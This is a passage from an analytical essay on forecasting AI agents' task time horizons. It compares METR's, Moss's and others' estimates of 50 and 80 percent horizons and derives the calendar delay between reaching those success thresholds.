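Two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI agent, even if their lengths are measured perfectly, as GPT-5's uneven record on two-hour tasks shows. Moss built his reanalysis around this variation, using a Bayesian item response model in which average difficulty rises with the logarithm of task length but each task also has its own difficulty. He found that a task one standard deviation harder than the average for its length was as hard for AI models as an average task 4.7 times longer. At two standard deviations,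 the factor was about 22.

The 80 percent horizon can mean the task length at which either typical or marginal success is 80 percent. Typical success is the success rate on a task of average difficulty for its length. Marginal success is the success rate on a task drawn at random from all tasks of a given length.

A hypothetical agent shows how they differ. Suppose its log-odds of success on any given kind of task fall by 0.6 each time the length doubles, and its 50 percent horizon is five hours. At every length, a third of the tasks are of average difficulty, a third are easier by 2.5 log-odds, and a third are harder by 2.5.

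| | 5-hour tasks | 1-hour tasks | 18-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy third | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| Average third (typical success) | 50% | 80% | 92% |
| Hard third | 8% | 25% | 49% |
| All tasks (marginal success) | 50% | 68% | 80% |

At five hours, the easy and hard tasks cancel out, so both definitions give a success rate of 50 percent. At one hour, the agent succeeds on a typical task 80 percent of the time. Easy tasks can exceed that rate by at most 20 points, while hard ones fall short of it by 55, so the average across tasks is below 80 percent. The agent's 80 percent horizon is therefore one hour under the typical definition and 18 minutes under the marginal one.

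Moss argued that marginal success is what matters in practice, because someone who gives an agent a task of a given length cannot choose one of average difficulty. He took METR's published horizons to be typical ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he calculated a typical 80 percent horizon of 21.1 minutes, reasonably close to METR's 15, and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. For the best models of early 2026, his marginal figure was about six minutes. He admitted that this sounded short but found it believable because models usually need a few tries to get longer tasks exactly right. He concluded that METR overstated 80 percent horizons by roughly a factor of ten, though he estimated that using the marginal definition delays his projected dates by only one to two years.

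### The exchange with METR

Kwa answered that METR's method is closer to marginal. When METR fits its curve, the points near one hour include every run on every task of about that length, easy or hard. METR does not calculate the average difficulty of tasks at each length, so it cannot find the typical horizon. Barry agreed. An analyst who gives each task its own difficulty has to average over those difficulties afterwards to get the marginal success rate, whereas a curve that ignores the differences already reflects them in its slope.

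The made-up agent shows what Barry means. A logistic curve that passes through 50 percent at five hours and 80 percent at 18 minutes falls by 0.34 log-odds per doubling of task length, although the agent's log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling on each individual kind of task. At one hour, the curve gives a success rate of 69 percent, almost exactly the true average of 68 percent.

Moss conceded that he had been wrong to describe METR's approach as typical. But he did not accept that it was marginal, because METR never explicitly averages over the differences between tasks. He suspected that its 80 percent figure was something else.

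Moss's concession removes his explanation for METR's supposed error, but the gap between METR's 42 minutes and his 5 remains unexplained. Kwa's account of the errors makes the lower figure hard to accept. Noise in the task lengths flattens METR's curve and pulls its 80 percent horizon below the true marginal value, which is in turn below the typical one. METR's figure should therefore be the lowest of the three, but Moss's marginal figure is far below it.

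Local regression supports METR here. It estimates the success rate at each task length mainly from tasks of similar length, whatever their difficulty, so it captures marginal success without a logistic curve or any assumption about how difficulty varies. It gave Opus 4.6 an 80 percent horizon of 67 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out a few months after Opus 4.5 and is somewhat stronger, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than tenfold.

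Barry guessed that the problem came from tasks whose human completion times METR staff had estimated. Moss's model used one measure of scatter for all tasks, so it counted errors in those estimates as differences in difficulty. Moss had said that his results treated human times as known, and that modelling them properly would probably narrow the gap between typical and marginal. Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, later added a layer to Moss's model for errors in the human times. The results changed little when the model allowed for noisier estimates, in line with a figure Barry had mentioned in the thread.

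Noise in the estimates can only be part of the answer. The scatter in difficulty widens the gap between typical and marginal success most when luck plays no part, so that a model always solves tasks below a certain difficulty and always fails those above it. On a bell curve, 80 percent of tasks lie below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the average, which on Moss's scale is a factor of 3.7 in length. With a typical horizon of 110 minutes, the marginal horizon should therefore be at most about 3.7 times shorter, or roughly 30 minutes, even with the errors in METR's estimates counted as scatter. Moss's was 22 times shorter. The rest of the gap probably arises because his analysis also allows tasks to differ in how sharply success rises with a model's ability. Strong models do little better than weak ones on some tasks, and including those tasks in the average lowers the success rate even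 at short lengths.

Barry had also built his own Bayesian model. He used the marginal definition, in which the 80 percent horizon is the task length at which a model has an expected 80 percent chance of success on a single attempt. For the leading models of late 2025, his horizons were about twice METR's, though most were still within METR's margins of error. He had included only tasks that people had completed, and he thought this explained some of the increase, since his 50 percent horizons were often higher too. Two analysts who used the same definition and versions of the same data therefore got estimates on opposite sides of METR's.

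### The range for one model

For Claude Opus 4.5, the published and implied values of the 80 percent horizon are these:

| Estimate | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| Moss, marginal | 5 min |
| METR, original suite | 27 min |
| METR, enlarged suite, before the March correction | 42 min |
| METR, enlarged suite, after the correction | 49 min |
| Barry's Bayesian model, original suite | about 55 min |
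| Moss, typical | 110 min |

To get his figure, Barry assumed that his general factor of two holds for this model. Kwa was not certain that the 5, 42 and 110 minutes referred to Opus 4.5.

The estimates range from 5 to 110 minutes, a factor of 22, but the two extremes deserve little weight. The 110-minute estimate measures something different from the others, and the 5-minute estimate conflicts with both the raw success rates and Moss's own estimate of the scatter. The remaining estimates run from 27 to about 55 minutes, and METR's rose toward Barry's as METR added tasks and repaired its fit. The 95 percent interval around METR's latest estimate runs from 21 to 105 minutes, which is wider than the range of the remaining estimates. It reflects the choice of tasks and chance variation between runs.

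The central estimate of Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon is 70 minutes, with an interval of 27 to 170. Leaving out METR's public tasks lowers the central estimate to 51 minutes, using a shared slope raises it to 96, and the most favourable of Barry's curves would raise it to about 140.

For this model, sampling error is worse at 50 percent success, where the interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The 50 percent horizon is near the length of the suite's longest tasks, and a handful of those tasks strongly affect the estimate. When METR left out the public tasks, the 50 percent horizon fell, almost entirely because of four machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.5 had passed them in 0, 25, 25 and 50 percent of runs, while Opus 4.6 passed three of them every time and the fourth in 86 percent of runs. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Compared with the 50 percent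 horizon, the 80 percent horizon is affected less by the shortage of long tasks and more by the choice of curve.

A published 80 percent horizon is uncertain by a factor of two to two and a half in either direction. Failures on easy tasks and noise in the task lengths both make METR's figure too low, so for a recent model the true marginal horizon is more likely to be above the published value than below it.

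## Why does a fixed ratio become a fixed delay?

When horizons double at a steady pace, an 80 percent horizon that is estimated too low by a factor of two reaches any given task length one doubling time late. In the same way, a fixed ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons corresponds to a delay of a fixed number of months.

Suppose the 50 percent horizon doubles every D months and the 80 percent horizon is always R times shorter. The 80 percent horizon then reaches a task length L at the moment the 50 percent horizon reaches R × L. So the threshold delay is the time the 50 percent horizon takes to grow from L to R × L. That is growth by a factor of R, or log₂ R doublings, and each doubling takes D months:

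threshold delay = D × log₂ R

The delay does not depend on the task length L. With a ratio of 5 and a doubling time of four months, the delay is 2.32 × 4, or a little over nine months. The 50 percent horizon takes that long to grow from one hour to five hours, or from one week to five weeks. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, the two trends are parallel lines. The ratio sets the vertical distance between them, and the delay is the horizontal distance.

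The 80 percent date for one task length is therefore the 50 percent date for a task R times as long. If R is five, agents will complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time at about the same date that they complete five-month tasks 50 percent of the time.

The lines stay parallel only if both horizons double at the same pace. In Kwa and colleagues' data they did, within the margin of error, and METR also describes the two trends as very similar.

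Past releases allow a rough check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 56 minutes, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of 92 minutes, so the frontier's 50 percent horizon passed 70 minutes between those releases. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026, ten to twelve months later. With o3's ratio of 4.6 and a doubling time of 131 days, the predicted delay is nine and a half months. The match is only suggestive, because METR measured the earlier models on its original task suite and Opus 4.6 on the enlarged one.

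### The same delay in log-odds

On METR's logistic curve, the number of doublings between the two horizons is log-odds(p)/β. Putting this in place of log₂ R gives a formula for any success rate p:

threshold delay = D × log-odds(p) / β

The fraction β/D has a meaning of its own. Consider only tasks that take a person eight hours, and follow the success rate on them as new models come out. Each time the horizon doubles, those tasks become half as long relative to it, and the log-odds of success rise by β. Since a doubling takes D months, agents gain β/D log-odds per month on tasks of that length. The delay is the log-odds still to be gained divided by the speed of gaining them:

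threshold delay = log-odds(p) ÷ log-odds gained per month on tasks of a fixed length

With a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of 110 days, agents gain about 0.17 log-odds a month. They need to gain 1.39 to go from 50 to 80 percent success, which takes a little over eight months.

This second form is more general because it requires only a steady rise in the success rate on the tasks in question, while the first requires a curve fitted across many task lengths and a ratio that stays constant over time. The second form therefore also works for tasks that nobody has timed. If agents gain log-odds faster on short tasks than on long ones, the ratio between the horizons changes and no single delay exists, but the second form still gives a separate delay for each task length.

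The calculation can also start from any success rate, without first finding the date of the 50 percent crossing. An agent that completes 30 percent of a class of tasks has log-odds of −0.85 on them and needs another 2.23 to reach 80 percent. At a gain of 0.17 a month, that takes about 13 months.

The slope must match the kind of success rate the forecaster cares about. The hypothetical agent used earlier to separate typical from marginal success has a slope of 0.6 on any one kind of task but 0.34 across all of them. If the horizon doubles every 110 days, the delay is eight months for a task of average difficulty and almost 15 months for a task drawn at random.

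The conversion also explains why Moss's tenfold disagreement with METR moved his dates by only one to two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 12 months at a doubling time of 110 days and 23 months at 207 days.

### How long the delay is

The table gives the delay in months for three horizon ratios and three doubling times. The first doubling time is the original estimate by Kwa and colleagues. The second, from the January 2026 update by METR (2026), covers models released since 2023. The third is the press figure from November 2026.

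| Horizon ratio | Doublings | Delay at 207 days | Delay at 131 days | Delay at 110 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 13.6 months | 8.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 5 | 2.3 | 15.8 months | 10.0 months | 8.4 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 22.6 months | 14.3 months | 12.0 months |

A faster trend shortens the delay in months but leaves it the same in doublings. At a ratio of 5, the delay is 16 months on the original trend and about eight on the latest one. Uncertainty about the ratio also shifts the date less when growth is fast. Going from a ratio of 5 to a ratio of 10 adds one doubling, which is almost seven months at the old pace and less than four at the new one.

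The delay grows if progress slows. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, describes a return toward seven-month doublings by 2027 as the most likely outcome, once AI companies can no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly. The delay at a ratio of five would then return to about 16 months.

The calendar delay matters to anyone who hopes to use the time between the first successes at a dangerous task and reliable success at it. That period has roughly halved, but the state of the technology at the end of it has not changed. However fast the trend, when agents can complete tasks of a given length 80 percent of the time, they can complete tasks five times as long 50 percent of the time.

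### A worked date

This example uses a task that needs one working month, or 167 hours. Press accounts of the update by Kinniment and colleagues report a time horizon of about a working week for the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The example assumes that this is a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours. The trend plots horizons against release dates, so the starting point is September 2026, when Astra came out.

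A working month is 4.2 times as long as a working week, which is 2.06 doublings. At 110 days per doubling, that takes 227 days, so the 50 percent horizon reaches a month at the end of April 2027. If the 50 percent horizon is five times the 80 percent horizon, the 80 percent horizon reaches a month 255 days (2.32 doublings) later, in January 2028. If the ratio is ten, the delay is a year, and the 80 percent horizon reaches a month at the end of April 2028.

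The 40 hours come from a rounded press figure, but other evidence gives a similar number. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will use AI agents to write software that they now buy, takes the newest values from METR's data file. For a model released in April 2026, these are 17.4 hours at 50 percent success and 3.1 hours at 80 percent, a ratio of 5.6. At a doubling time of 131 days, 17.4 hours becomes 39 hours by September. The agreement may be partly luck, because METR distrusts its old suite above 16 hours.

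*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports Benjamin Todd's estimate that the best models complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, inferred this from Anthropic's internal capability index. Starting from 30 hours would make every date about six weeks later. The commentary also compares benchmark projections with real work, and this comparison implies a current 80 percent horizon of roughly six to nine hours, close to the eight hours expected from a ratio of five.

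The worked date also fits with a calculation in *METR Time Horizons* that models in early 2028 would have horizons of something like six months if the pace of early 2026 continued. At a ratio of five, an 80 percent horizon of one month corresponds to a 50 percent horizon of five months.

Other doubling times give other dates from the same starting point:

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50 percent | At 80 percent, ratio 5 | At 80 percent, ratio 10 |
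|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | March 2027 | October 2027 | January 2028 |
| 110 days (late-2026 press figure) | April 2027 | January 2028 | April 2028 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | June 2027 | April 2028 | August 2028 |
| 207 days (original trend) | November 2027 | March 2029 | October 2029 |

### Threshold error and trend error

Using the date for 50 percent success when the question is about 80 percent success gives an answer 8 to 12 months too early at the current pace. This error always makes the date too early, and better data on the trend do not reduce it.

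Someone who uses the right threshold still has to choose a ratio. Ratios from 4 to 10 put the 80 percent date for a month-long task between December 2027 and April 2028, a spread of almost five months. The doubling time is a larger source of uncertainty. Malo and colleagues estimated 129 days for models released since 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 102 to 154 days. Over the 4.4 doublings from the present 50 percent horizon to a month at 80 percent, that interval puts the date between December 2027 and July 2028, a spread of seven and a half months. The choice of starting year for the trend matters even more. As the table shows, doubling times of 89 and 207 days give dates 17 months apart.

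An error in the ratio shifts every date by the same number of months, while an error in the doubling time accumulates with every doubling. For a task of one working year, which Malo and colleagues count as 2,000 hours, the ratio accounts for less than five months of uncertainty in the date, and the interval for the doubling time accounts for almost 14. For a task of one working day, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the ratio. If the ratio is 4, the best models of September 2026 already had an 80 percent horizon of ten hours. If it is 10, their horizon was four hours, and the trend would not reach eight hours until about January 2027.

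A systematic error in METR's human completion times would move the 50 and 80 percent dates together, leaving the delay between them unchanged, because it would scale both horizons by the same factor. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the usual spread between one person's time and another's would move models' horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months.

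### A published projection

Malo and colleagues made their own projection from METR's data and got longer delays than the simple formula gives. They fitted one straight line to the logarithms of the 50 percent horizons and another to those of the 80 percent horizons. They did this separately for models released since 2023 and since 2019, then extended the lines to tasks of several lengths. The last row of the table gives the gap between their 50 and 80 percent dates.

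| | Models since 2023 | Models since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Week-long tasks at 50 percent | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| Month-long tasks at 50 percent | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| Month-long tasks at 80 percent | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Year-long tasks at 80 percent | January 2030 | August 2032 |
| Delay for month-long tasks | 12 months | 21 months |

The 80 percent dates range from September 2028 on the fast trend to August 2030 on the slow one. Raising the threshold from 50 to 80 percent delays the date by 12 months on the fast trend and 21 months on the slow one. Comparing the whole range with September 2027, the fast trend's 50 percent date, gives a delay of one to three years, but the three-year figure also includes the difference between the trends.

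At a ratio of five and a doubling time of 129 days, the formula gives a delay of ten months. For the longer trend, the dates for week-long and month-long tasks imply a doubling time of about 177 days, which gives a delay of 13 or 14 months.

The difference arises mainly because separately fitted lines need not be parallel. Malo and colleagues do not report a doubling time at 80 percent, but their dates imply one. Going from a working month to a working year takes 3.6 doublings. On the trend since 2019, the 80 percent line covers them in 24 months, so it doubles about every 204 days, against 177 for the 50 percent line. The two lines move apart, and the delay grows with task length. If D₅₀ and D₈₀ are the two doubling times, and H and R are the 50 percent horizon and the ratio at the start, the delay for tasks of length L is

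threshold delay = D₈₀ × log₂ R + (D₈₀ − D₅₀) × log₂(L/H)

When the doubling times are equal, the second term is zero and the simple formula applies. The published dates imply that the two long-run lines were about 5.4 times apart in April 2026, with the 50 percent line at roughly four hours. If both had kept doubling every 177 days, the delay would be 14 months for tasks of any length. The slower growth at 80 percent adds another seven months for a month-long task, and would add more for a year-long one.

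The case for separate growth rates is weak on the trend since 2023. The 80 percent dates imply a doubling time of 136 days, but they are rounded to the nearest month, so anything from about 127 to 144 days would fit, including the 50 percent line's 129. Most of the extra delay on this trend comes from the ratio between the lines. In April 2026 the 50 percent line was almost six times as high as the 80 percent line, which makes the delay about 11 months. Rounding or slightly slower growth in the 80 percent line could account for the twelfth month.

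Kwa and colleagues found no difference between the growth rates of the 50 and 80 percent horizons in data up to April 2025, so the long-run trends must have diverged because of later models. Readers commenting on *METR Time Horizons* noticed the divergence early in 2026. One pointed out that the 80 percent horizons seemed to return to their earlier, slower growth after o3, and another replied that the two horizons had previously risen together. A third suspected that measurement noise had inflated the latest 50 percent horizons.

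Malo and colleagues also left the model with the 17.4-hour horizon out of both fits, following METR's rule about values above 16 hours. That model's horizons were 1.6 to 1.7 times higher than the recent trend lines at both success rates, so including it would probably make both dates earlier and change the delay very little.

Their sampling interval for the 50 percent date, from resampling the models 10,000 times, runs from April 2027 to February 2028. That is five months either side of the central date, and raising the threshold from 50 to 80 percent moves the projection more than twice that far. The interval leaves out uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks and about whether the trend will continue.

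A backtest in the same study gives an idea of that last risk. Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to the frontier models of 2023 and 2024 and compared it with the next eight frontier models. All eight had longer 50 percent horizons than the trend predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. That is 1.8 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the pace they estimated. The acceleration therefore made dates read off the older trend too late by almost as much as switching from an 80 to a 50 percent threshold would move a forecast earlier.

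Their current line may also give dates that are too late. It reaches week-long tasks in December 2026, three months after the release of the models that press accounts credit with that horizon. Because of those three months and the slower doubling time, their 50 percent date for month-long tasks is September 2027, while the worked example gives April 2027. At 80 percent, their date is September 2028 and the example's is January 2028. A bit under half of that difference comes from their longer delay between the 50 and 80 percent dates.

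## When does the delay stop being constant?

The simple formula gives the same delay for every task length and every year. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which compares leading models with "meek" ones that improve more slowly, also assumes that the success curve keeps its slope as it shifts toward longer tasks over time. It fixes that slope by setting the 50 percent horizon at five times the 80 percent horizon. With METR's original doubling time of seven months, the delay for leading models is about 16 months at every task length. A meek model that moves along the trend at half the speed has twice the delay, because it gains log-odds half as fast.

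Real progress could depart from this. The curve could slide faster over time, or its slope could change from one generation of models to the next. Difficulty may also rise with task length less evenly than a logistic curve assumes.

### When growth accelerates

Faster progress shortens the delay because agents' log-odds of success rise more quickly. Suppose the 50 percent horizon is 40 hours in September 2026, the next doubling takes 110 days, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the horizons at the two success thresholds stay five times apart, the delay is 7.8 months for 40-hour tasks, 6.3 months for month-long tasks and 4.3 months for year-long tasks. With steady 110-day doublings, it would be 8.4 months for all three.

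*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis by Jonas Moss, estimates dates for this effect. Moss gave each model an ability score and tried four trajectories for how ability rises with release date. A straight line corresponds to steady doubling, which he estimated happens every 4.3 months. A quadratic curve accelerates. A power law can accelerate or slow down, depending on its fitted exponent, and his accelerated. An S-curve levels off at a ceiling. The table gives his average dates for month-long tasks and the delays calculated from them.

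| Growth shape | 50 percent | 80 percent, typical | 80 percent, marginal | Delay, typical | Delay, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | September 2028 | February 2029 | October 2030 | 5 months | 25 months |
| Power law | January 2028 | April 2028 | June 2029 | 3 months | 17 months |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 | 3 months | 14 months |

Moss also projected dates for tasks that would take a person 125 years. Under steady growth the delays are again 5 and 25 months, as the simple formula predicts. Under quadratic growth the marginal delay falls from 14 months for month-long tasks to 12 months for 125-year tasks, and under the power law it falls from 17 months to 15 months.

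The choice between steady and quadratic growth changes the projected date more at a higher success threshold. For month-long tasks, the two projections are 10 months apart at 50 percent success and 21 months apart at marginal 80 percent, because acceleration brings the 50 percent date forward and also shortens the delay between it and the 80 percent date.

These dates are later than those in the worked example, partly because Moss seems to use a calendar month of about 730 hours. If his month were 167 working hours, his steady line would give the best models of December 2025 a horizon of about 50 minutes, but METR had measured nearly five hours. His marginal delays also depend on his very low marginal horizons, which conflict with METR's and Barry's estimates. A ratio of five at his doubling time would give a delay of ten months, which is between his two figures.

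He writes in his summary that the choice between typical and marginal success moves the dates by no more than about a year. That roughly fits the accelerating shapes, where the two 80 percent dates for month-long tasks are 11 and 14 months apart. In his steady-growth table, they are 20 months apart because his typical horizon is more than 20 times his marginal one. That is about four and a half doublings, and each takes 4.3 months.

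We can't tell from the data which shape is right, because Moss found that all four fit equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points, and their calibration was nearly identical. Thomas Kwa pointed out that METR has results going back to 2019 and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older results, the scores came even closer together, within about three points. The older results also put a bend in the trend, around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that a single smooth curve could not follow well. Moss had considered fitting two straight lines joined at a break but did not try it because each fit took too long. Two such lines would give one constant delay before the break and a shorter one after it.

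He also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, as the horizon would after 1,100 days if each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last. His estimate of the date barely moved from his starting assumption, so the data contain almost no information about it.

If progress follows an S-curve, the delay grows rather than shrinks, because each further gain in log-odds takes longer as ability nears the ceiling. The S-curve fits past data as well as the other curves do. On some tasks near the ceiling, agents would reach 50 percent success but never 80 percent. Moss left the S-curve out of his 80 percent tables because it almost never reached month-long tasks at all.

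Individual releases are also weak evidence about a curve's shape. When METR announced GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, tdo took it as strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April. That curve put the horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. tdo was right to doubt the date, since METR's current figure for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models of that autumn, is about 49 minutes. But METR's data file lists 3.1 hours for a model released in April 2026, so the curve was only months early, and a wrong starting point could explain that as easily as a wrong shape.

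### When the slope drifts

If newer models have shallower success curves, the ratio between the two horizons grows and the 80 percent horizon doubles more slowly than the 50 percent horizon. Let g be the number of doublings between the two horizons, which is 1.39 divided by the slope. Then

doublings per year at 80 percent = doublings per year at 50 percent − yearly increase in g

Suppose the slope falls from 0.6 to 0.5 in a year, which raises g from 2.3 to 2.8. If the 50 percent horizon doubles every 110 days, it doubles 3.3 times that year, while the 80 percent horizon doubles only 2.9 times, or once every 128 days. If the curves become steeper instead, the 80 percent horizon grows faster than the 50 percent horizon and the delay shrinks.

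METR's first data showed almost no drift. Kwa and colleagues found a three-day difference between the two doubling times, which would reduce the ratio by only about a tenth over the six years of data. The long-run lines that Malo and colleagues fitted a year later drift apart, but METR (2026) got its best predictions from a single slope for all models, which would rule out any drift. The recent drift may come mostly from noise in the slopes of a few models.

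*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) compared the two thresholds with a method that needs far fewer human completion times. It pooled results on METR's tasks with those on four other benchmarks: software bugs, machine-learning competitions, security contests and GDPval, a collection of professional work from 44 occupations. An item response model estimated each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability from passes and failures alone. The paper then used METR's human times to convert difficulty into hours, including for tasks that nobody had timed. Each unit of difficulty corresponded to a 2.26-fold increase in human time. On the security contests, 92 percent of the estimates were within a factor of two of the recorded human times.

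The best models in their data, from late 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of about two hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 40 minutes, a ratio of three. Their text gives a doubling time of about six months at both thresholds, but the caption of their 80 percent chart gives seven, a difference small enough to be hidden by rounding. If both horizons double every six months, the delay is nine and a half months at any task length. If the 80 percent horizon takes seven, the delay grows by a month each time task length doubles. A working month is more than six doublings longer than two hours, so the delay for month-long tasks would be more than 17 months.

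The ratio of three is probably too low. To get one result for each model and task, Liu and colleagues counted a METR task as solved if the model passed at least half of its runs. This treats a model that passes five of eight runs the same as one that passes all eight, although an 80 percent threshold is meant to distinguish them. The effect should be modest, because most sets of runs are all passes or all failures.

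Their results also suggest that the delay depends on the kind of work. Success rose with ability about 3.6 times as steeply on METR's tasks as on GDPval. On their figures, models would go from 50 to 80 percent success on a task of known difficulty in about two and a half months for METR's tasks and about nine months for GDPval. An AI model graded the GDPval work without seeing an expert's answer, so some of the difference may come from the grading.

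Liu and colleagues also found that OpenAI's o3 had a shorter 80 percent horizon than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. They suggest that extended reasoning helps more on tasks that a model sometimes solves than on tasks it solves reliably. If so, a new training method could lengthen the 50 percent horizon before the 80 percent horizon, which would temporarily lengthen the delay. METR's measurements do not show this for o3, whose 80 percent horizon of 20 minutes matched the best at the time. Liu and colleagues had no METR results for o3, so they estimated its horizon entirely from the other benchmarks.

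### When difficulty rises unevenly with length

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a spline:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is a model's ability, t is the task length, and f converts length into difficulty. All the models share the same f, and the only restriction on it is that difficulty cannot fall as tasks get longer. Barry had tried splines without improving on the logistic curve with a shared slope, probably because he gave each model its own spline.

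The fitted f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Within that range, a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly more difficult for an AI model. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both look the same on METR's chart.

To check whether the bend was real, the researchers divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups, and predicted the results on the fifth. They scored the predictions with four measures, two of which test the 50 and 80 percent horizons directly, and weighted the tasks in three ways. The spline and a fuller model that also gives each task its own difficulty both beat the logistic curve with a shared slope on all 12 scores. Most of the improvement came from AI models with 50 percent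 horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models the curves almost coincide, so the flat stretch is little evidence about the current frontier.

The human completion times may explain part of the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Longer instructions can therefore make a task look longer without making it harder for an AI model.

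If f bends, the ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons is no longer constant. An agent that succeeds half the time at one length succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks 1.39 log-odds easier. How much shorter those tasks are depends on how steeply difficulty rises with length in that range. Suppose difficulty rises by 0.6 log-odds per doubling of length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only 0.1. Suppose also that agents gain 0.17 log-odds a month.

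| 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Horizon ratio | Delay for tasks as long as the 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 38 seconds | 47 | 8 months |
| 2 hours | 8 minutes | 15 | 8 months |
| 10 hours | 2 hours | 5 | 8 months |

The delay stays the same even though the ratio varies almost tenfold. Tasks of a given length have a fixed difficulty, whatever the shape of f, so agents that gain log-odds at a constant rate always take the same time to go from 50 to 80 percent success on them.

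A forecaster who converts a single model's ratio into months would get a delay of about 20 months from the agent in the first row. The log-odds form of the delay formula avoids this error because it does not use the ratio.

This argument requires ability to rise steadily, and there is some evidence that it does. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores to fit METR's chart, the scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² of 0.996). Their own recalculated horizons matched less closely. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length. Neither fit uses release dates, so if this is right, the chart's straight trend line means that ability has risen steadily.

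The argument also requires the spread of difficulty to be the same at every task length, but the fuller model lets it vary. A wider spread leaves the 50 percent date unchanged but lengthens the delay, because agents need more ability to make up for the hard tasks. The next table uses the same speed of 0.17 log-odds a month and assumes that difficulty follows a bell curve at each length.

| Spread of difficulty (standard deviation, in log-odds) | Log-odds to gain between 50 and 80 percent marginal success | Delay |
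|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 8 months |
| 1 | 1.6 | 10 months |
| 2 | 2.2 | 13 months |
| 3 | 2.9 | 17 months |

If the spread were 2 for day-long tasks and 3 for month-long tasks, the delays would be 13 and 17 months. The delay at each length would stay the same from year to year, but a delay measured on short tasks would underestimate the delay on long ones. METR's suite is a poor guide to whether the spread widens with task length, because most of its longest tasks have only estimated human times, and errors in those estimates look the same as differences in difficulty.

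Other analysts have found straighter relationships. Liu and colleagues report that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, with an R² of 0.81, and Moss also saw little curvature. These findings are compatible with a local bend, because METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours, almost 17 doublings, and a flat stretch of four doublings only slightly worsens the overall fit of a straight line.

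On some kinds of work, task length barely predicts success. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates horizons for AI models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. It measures how much the log-odds of failure rise each time the time a human needs doubles, and on some benchmarks the rise is close to zero. The 50 percent horizon on such a benchmark is mostly noise from the fit, and so is its ratio to the 80 percent horizon. The delay can still be estimated, because models that improve steadily on a benchmark take a definite time to go from 50 to 80 percent success, whether or not its longer questions are harder.

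Nobody knows what f looks like beyond 30 hours, where METR's tasks end. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should stay straight, and sketch a hypothetical continuation that bends again. Models would reach 50 percent success on month-long tasks sooner if f were flat between a working week and a working month, and later if it were steep. In either case, the delay between that date and the date for a higher success rate would stay the same, as long as ability kept rising at the same speed and the spread of difficulty didn't change.

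### When the pace changes between the two dates

The delay depends only on progress made after agents reach 50 percent success, but a doubling time estimated from METR's chart measures progress before then. In the worked example, agents reach 50 percent on month-long tasks at the end of April 2027 and 80 percent in January 2028, if the horizon keeps doubling every 110 days and the ratio is five. If the doubling time went back to 207 days as soon as agents reached 50 percent, they would reach 80 percent in late August 2028. If it fell to the 89 days that METR estimated for models released since 2024, they would reach 80 percent in late November 2027. If the slowdown to 207 days began halfway through the remaining doublings, the delay would be 12 months.

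Kwa and colleagues expect that training models to act as agents, and eventually automating AI research, will speed up the growth of task horizons. They say limits on how fast companies can add computing power could slow it, although better algorithms might partly make up for this.

Automating AI research could shorten the delay. Agents with a month-long horizon at 50 percent success could already be useful in AI research, since researchers can discard the failed attempts. Any speed-up would begin around the time agents reach that horizon at 50 percent success, and it would shorten the wait until they reach it at a higher success rate. Kwa and colleagues do not make this argument, but they say they cannot rule out that a system with a one-month horizon would transform society even at 50 percent reliability.

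Deliberate limits on AI development can lengthen the delay, depending on when they take effect. Nguyen and Fithian note that the prospect of a slowdown became front-page news in the United States in the summer of 2026. A six-month halt before agents reach 50 percent success on a task postpones both that date and the date they reach a higher threshold by six months, so the delay is unchanged. A six-month halt between the two dates adds six months to the delay.

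## Can the curve be trusted at 90 or 99 percent?

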